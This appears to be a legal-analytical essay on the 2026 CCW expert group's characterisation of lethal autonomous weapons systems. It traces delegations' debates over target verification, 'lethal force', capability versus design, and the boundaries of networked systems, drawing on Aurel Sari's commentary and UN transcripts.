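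People can complete all four tasks before launch if a human picks the target. If the weapon picks it, they can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but they cannot know whether an object the sensor later detects is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. The Harpy and the SPICE-250 gather the information, assess whether an object matches and single out the target themselves. Sari concludes that the operator cannot fully meet the duty when activating the weapon. He supports this with the treaty's wording, "the objectives to be attacked", and with military manuals such as Norway's, which requires a planned attack to locate "the right person".

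According to Sari's account of its position paper, the ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Because the weapon acts alone after activation, users must make that judgment before they activate it. They must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it operates, would be lawful. The ICRC therefore wants strict limits on targets, duration, area and situations of use.

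Sari's best reply uses the ICRC's own commitments. The ICRC rejects classifying objects as military objectives in advance, because attackers must keep checking a proposed target. It also wants attackers to keep gathering information during the attack where feasible. Once an autonomous weapon is activated, only the machine is there to do this. Sari adds that if humans had to make every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, yet the ICRC wants to prohibit only some.

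The ICRC could reasonably answer that matching a radar signal to a library is a factual check, even if the law depends on the result. A commander who knows an area well and limits the attack to an hour may reasonably judge that anything transmitting that signal there will be a hostile radar. The machine then looks for the fact on which the commander's legal judgment depends. Article 57 requires attackers to do what is feasible, and human attackers often cannot be certain about every object either. A commander who cannot make such a judgment should set tighter limits or not launch the weapon.

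Much therefore depends on whether recognizing a particular object is itself a legal determination. Sari says recognition and legal determination are too mixed to separate. This is persuasive for a bomb that uses visual features as stand-ins for military status, but less so for the Harpy, because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar. He is right, though, that a commander's forecast about an area differs from knowledge of the object the weapon finds there. Proportionality widens the gap, since the expected harm to civilians depends on who is near the actual target when the weapon strikes.

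One rule requires an attack to be directed at a specific military objective. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) reported disagreement over whether that objective can be a class of targets. The ICRC relied on this rule in Geneva when it asked for the wording "group of specific targets".

Sari thinks the exclusion draws the line exactly where the duty to verify requires it. That works for the single vehicle if the weapon strikes soon after launch. It works less well for the convoy, because nobody may have checked each truck and one could be carrying wounded soldiers. It also works badly for Brazil's loitering munition, where someone properly verifies the target on Monday, but the crew surrenders before the weapon strikes on Wednesday. Article 57 still binds the people who planned these attacks, but if the exclusion has no timing condition, the report's paragraphs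 on human control over LAWS do not apply to the attacks.

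## What "lethal" and "capable" mean, and where a system ends

A weapon that chooses its own targets is a LAWS under paragraph 25 only if it can also engage them "in a way that results in loss of life". The GGE on LAWS settled on those words in the last days of the talks. The opening sentence of its December 2025 draft had no such condition and used "lethal" only in the term "lethal autonomous weapon system".

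Under subparagraph B of that draft, a system still counted as a LAWS even if someone could use it without killing anyone, for instance to destroy objects or cause injury. This was part of a compromise. Panama later recalled that some delegations had insisted on keeping the word "lethal" because it is in the group's own title, and that subparagraph B reassured the others. Austria thought the word unnecessary, since IHL has no category of lethal weapons. Belgium called accepting the word a major concession.

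### The demand for a lethality test

On the morning of 31 August, several governments asked for lethality to be in the definition itself, as well as in the title. According to the United Nations transcript, the United States read out a version in which the system engages a target "with lethal force". Israel proposed the same three words. India insisted on them and was willing to give up subparagraph B in return. It pointed out that there is no agreed international definition of "lethal" for armed conflict, and it thought the group had too little time left to write one.

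Russia asked for the words "causing death to a person". It argued that the group's mandate concerns lethal weapons and that, without these words, the characterization would cover cases where only infrastructure was damaged. It would accept subparagraph B only alongside such a test. China wanted the text to state that LAWS are designed to kill people and capable of doing so.

Norway replied that "lethal" describes at most a capacity to kill. If a weapon had to cause a death to count as lethal, nobody could classify it until after it had fired.

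In den Bosch put "with lethal force" on the screen that afternoon and said openly that some delegations would not accept the paragraph without it. Panama asked what the phrase meant, because a civilian hit by an autonomous weapon might lose a limb and survive. According to the United Nations transcript, he later offered a definition from criminal law: force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious bodily injury. This would have met much of Panama's concern, but he did not propose adding it to the text.

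Russia also found "lethal force" unclear and suggested "with lethal consequences" or "with a lethal impact". The chair objected that nobody knows the consequences until someone has used the weapon. Pakistan said it could consider "lethal force" if the phrase described the kind of force a system can apply, but would struggle to support wording about consequences.

Switzerland asked what the others wanted to exclude, and suggested "with force". Brazil could accept either that or "physical force", which would leave out systems that have no physical effects. The United States said it could be open-minded about dropping "lethal", and New Zealand and Peru also welcomed the Swiss idea. By the evening, In den Bosch had doubts about "physical" and had narrowed the choice to "with lethal force" or "with force".

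The next morning, Israel, Greece and Japan supported adding "with lethal force". Japan argued that the phrase would not limit the category to weapons whose use ends in death, because subparagraph B would still apply. Belgium feared that the phrase would exclude weapons with no inherent lethal or kinetic capability, such as cyber weapons and "less than lethal" weapons. It preferred no addition but could accept "force", as could Norway. Canada preferred "force", which it considered closer to IHL. Denmark also preferred "force", noting that the IHL rules on means and methods of warfare have no lethality criterion, but it would accept "lethal force" for the sake of consensus.

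The words "with force" would have been an easy compromise because they change so little. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Belgium itself remarked that any weapon implies a use of force. For the same reason, the words did not provide the real lethality test that some governments wanted.

### The origin of "results in loss of life"

The group adopted neither phrase. No delegation proposed "in a way that results in loss of life" during the formal discussions of paragraph 25 on 31 August and 1 September. In den Bosch came closest at the end of the second day's discussion, when he mentioned a suggestion to describe the weapon's potential effect and said it gave him something to think about. He then moved the paragraph to informal talks.

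The words "loss of life" were already in subparagraph B, so he may have borrowed them from there. The new phrase is closest in meaning to Russia's proposal, since Russia had explained "lethal consequences" as the loss of human life. This similarity is some evidence that Russia asked for the final wording, but it is not proof, and several other governments also wanted lethality in the opening sentence.

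The choice is still surprising. On 31 August, the chair had said that the text should not describe a necessary result, and "results in" does so when read alone. The sentence avoids Norway's objection because "is capable of" comes before that phrase.

### Capability instead of purpose

The June draft covered systems that "can" identify, select and engage a target. Israel and India wanted to replace "can" with "designed to". Israel argued that definitions of weapons are based on design because design reflects intended use. India said the change was not a red line. It also distinguished its wording from "primarily designed to", a phrase in the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons that had led to disputes.

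China went furthest, proposing on the afternoon of 31 August to limit the category to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It gave the example of a device that marks or lights up targets on a battlefield. Such a device could hit and kill someone in extreme circumstances, but China did not think that should make the device a LAWS.

In den Bosch answered with the example of the German 88-millimetre gun, which was built to shoot down aircraft but turned out to be an excellent anti-tank weapon. Norway had already made a stronger objection, that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect rather than specifically to kill people. China's test would therefore cover little besides anti-personnel weapons. It would exclude an autonomous drone that hunts tanks, even though the drone's missile kills the crew.

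The Israeli and Indian wording was milder. A drone with a built-in mode for choosing and attacking targets is designed to do those things, whether or not its maker intends it to kill anyone. But Switzerland warned that a design test shifts attention to a system's stated purpose and away from what it can do, and the government that buys a weapon can strongly influence how that purpose is stated.

The chair's draft of 31 August briefly weakened the capability test by dropping "can" and referring to components "that operate together to identify, select and engage". Ireland thought that "to" could suggest design and intent. Russia, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and the United States wanted "can" back, while Israel and Greece preferred "to". India liked "to" as a middle way between "can" and "designed to". Russia and China agreed that the text needed a lethality element but disagreed about purpose.

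The adopted sentence uses "is capable of", which settled the matter in favour of "can". On 4 September, In den Bosch said that these words govern everything that follows, including the manner of engagement. The purpose a system was designed for and its primary function do not matter. According to the United Nations transcript, he added that the group had considered proposals to use those criteria but had not adopted them, and that delegations should read the opening sentence and subparagraph B as a single package.

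On this reading, the two provisions are consistent. A system falls into the category if it is capable of even one kind of autonomous attack that kills, whatever non-lethal uses it also has. Austria, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates had feared that a lethality element would contradict subparagraph B. South Korea and Australia had rightly replied that it would not, provided that the opening sentence was about capability.

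Subparagraph B does not cover a system that can never kill. On 31 August, Senegal asked whether the group should exclude autonomous systems just because they lack lethal force. The chair answered that subparagraph B includes them, since they damage objects or cause injury. That is hard to reconcile with the text, because subparagraph B concerns the non-lethal use of something that is already a LAWS. The chair's statement of 4 September, which refers only to systems "with the mentioned capability", deserves more weight because it is later and more deliberate than his quick answer during a debate.

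"Capable" does not mean "good at" either. South Africa proposed that a LAWS must "positively" identify its target, to add certainty and help with accountability. Norway sympathized but pointed out that this would exclude weapons too crude to identify targets reliably, which are more worrying than accurate ones. The adopted sentence, as quoted by EJIL: Talk!, does not include "positively".

### A drone, an interceptor and a weapon that disables

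An armed drone that finds and attacks vehicles on its own is a LAWS even if its operators never send it after people on foot. The opening sentence requires a possible loss of life but not a human target, and a missile fired at a truck can kill whoever is inside. Subparagraph B keeps the drone in the category even if the truck turns out to be empty. A drone that attacks only bridges or radar stations is also a LAWS if the explosion could kill someone there. Russia had wanted to exclude attacks on infrastructure alone from the characterization, but the final wording does little to exclude them.

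An interceptor that can hit only incoming missiles is a harder case. Missiles carry no one, so destroying one kills nobody directly, although debris may fall on people below. If falling debris were enough, almost any weapon that uses physical force would be lethal, and the new phrase would exclude little more than "with force" would have. It makes more sense to ask whether hitting the target can itself kill, and by that test this interceptor falls outside the definition.

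The word "nothing" matters, however, because if the same gun can also fire by itself at a crewed aircraft or a small boat, it is capable of killing, and its owner can no longer argue that its main job is to stop missiles. If the manufacturer adds a software setting that prevents the gun from firing at crewed aircraft, the chair's statement does not settle whether the gun has lost that capability or is merely not using it. A setting that a technician can reverse in a minute should probably not count as a loss of capability, but a government with many such guns will be tempted to say that it does.

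An autonomous weapon built only to disable people, such as a stun weapon, still meets the test if it can kill some of the people it hits. A drone that only throws nets over other small drones probably does not. The test leaves a gap for weapons that can injure badly but cannot kill, such as a laser that can only blind. Another CCW protocol already bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, but the paragraphs on LAWS would not cover an autonomous weapon that has a comparable effect and is not banned in this way.

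Belgium's worry about less-lethal weapons was therefore partly justified. The adopted wording may be more likely to cover its other example, cyber weapons, than Brazil's "physical force". An autonomous program that shuts down a hospital's electricity could kill people without any explosion, but the definition would cover it only if such an operation counts as engaging a target.

### Where the system ends

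A LAWS can consist of several separate units. Russia stressed on 31 August that the parts that select targets or exercise command may be in different units from the part that attacks, and it wanted the characterization to cover both these systems and single-unit ones. Mexico, Brazil and Pakistan disagreed with Russia about lethality but shared this aim. It was difficult to cover multi-unit systems without also covering everything that sends them data.

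The November 2024 draft described an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. This became a "functionally integrated combination" in December 2025, and the June 2026 draft applied "functionally integrated" to the components alone. The United Kingdom objected that the term has no understood definition. Israel thought the term could cover external sources of information and proposed "their integral technological components" instead. The United States wanted to make clear that the system as a whole, rather than one of its components, identifies and selects targets. India was concerned about research, because many of these components have more civilian uses than military ones.

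In den Bosch replaced the term with "operate together" on 31 August. He said this conveyed the same meaning in simpler language and avoided a term that delegations understood differently. Most of those who commented could accept it. The United Arab Emirates thought the old wording was more precise, and Bangladesh feared the new wording would create uncertainty about networked systems.

In his October analysis for EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari doubts that "operate together" means the same as functional integration. He argues that a component was functionally integrated into a weapon system only if the weapon needed it to operate. A military weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station would not have been part of the system. Components can "operate together" much more loosely. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a candidate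 target, an analytical program may process the data, and whichever weapon is best placed may attack. The next attack may involve a different sensor and weapon, so it may not be possible to tell in advance which combination is the LAWS.

Sari argues that the word "capable" widens the category further. Read literally, he says, the word may bring in individual sensors and programs simply because they could contribute to an attack. States might then have to review them under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires its parties to check whether new weapons are lawful. (The campaign group Article 36 takes its name from this provision.) He finds it unclear whether anyone intended this breadth, though he does not call it a flaw.

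His comparison of the two phrases is convincing. Suppose an army connects an old border radar to an autonomous drone that can also find targets with its own camera. The drone does not need the radar, so the radar would have been outside the system under the old wording, as Sari understands it. The new wording arguably includes the radar whenever the two work together.

The argument about "capable" is weaker. In the adopted sentence, the combination as a whole must be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. A radar that could contribute to an attack does not have that capability by itself, so it can be at most a component of a LAWS.

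Even then, paragraph 25 cannot extend anyone's duties under Article 36, because it is not binding. A competent review of the drone would have to examine the radar data anyway, since the data affect which targets the drone attacks. The main problem for reviewers is that the network changes, so a correct list of the components under review may be out of date within a week.

Some evidence suggests that delegations wanted a narrower boundary. Australia said on 31 August that the text did not aim to capture decision-support systems that provide information to a LAWS, though it was commenting on the phrase "functionally integrated". When the chair explained several other phrases on 4 September, he did not record a similar understanding about "operating together", so anyone in a later dispute would have to rely on his brief remark that the meaning had stayed the same.

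### How outsiders and critics judged the text

The strongest praise for paragraph 25 was for earlier drafts. In its working paper, the ICRC praised the July draft's characterization, which described components as "functionally integrated" and did not mention loss of life in its opening sentence. At the meeting on 31 August, it called the paragraph a package deal that the group could not dilute any further. The ICRC had asked for a broad characterization that captures all systems of concern. The lethality condition added later narrows the category, at least on paper, so the ICRC's praise does not necessarily apply to the adopted version.

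Stop Killer Robots also found the August text workable, but thought someone could read the opening sentence too restrictively. It complained that the elements did not address anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Austria called the draft careful and balanced that morning and opposed any further narrowing. In the afternoon, after the chair had added "with lethal force", Austria said it would have to look at the whole paragraph again.

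Reactions after 4 September mostly concern the report as a whole. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria told the preparatory committee that the outcome was well below its expectations, but that the common understanding was no minor feat and should now become the basis for negotiating a protocol. Human Rights Watch's mixed verdict was also general. Campaign groups' first criticism was that leading countries were dragging their feet, according to an AFP report on the news site Citizen Digital. The agreed text was not yet public, so we can infer little from this about their view of the characterization.

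Sari considers the adopted wording a mixed success. He credits the group with describing autonomous weapons in detail but thinks it left key questions unresolved, and he expects those questions to return in any future negotiations.
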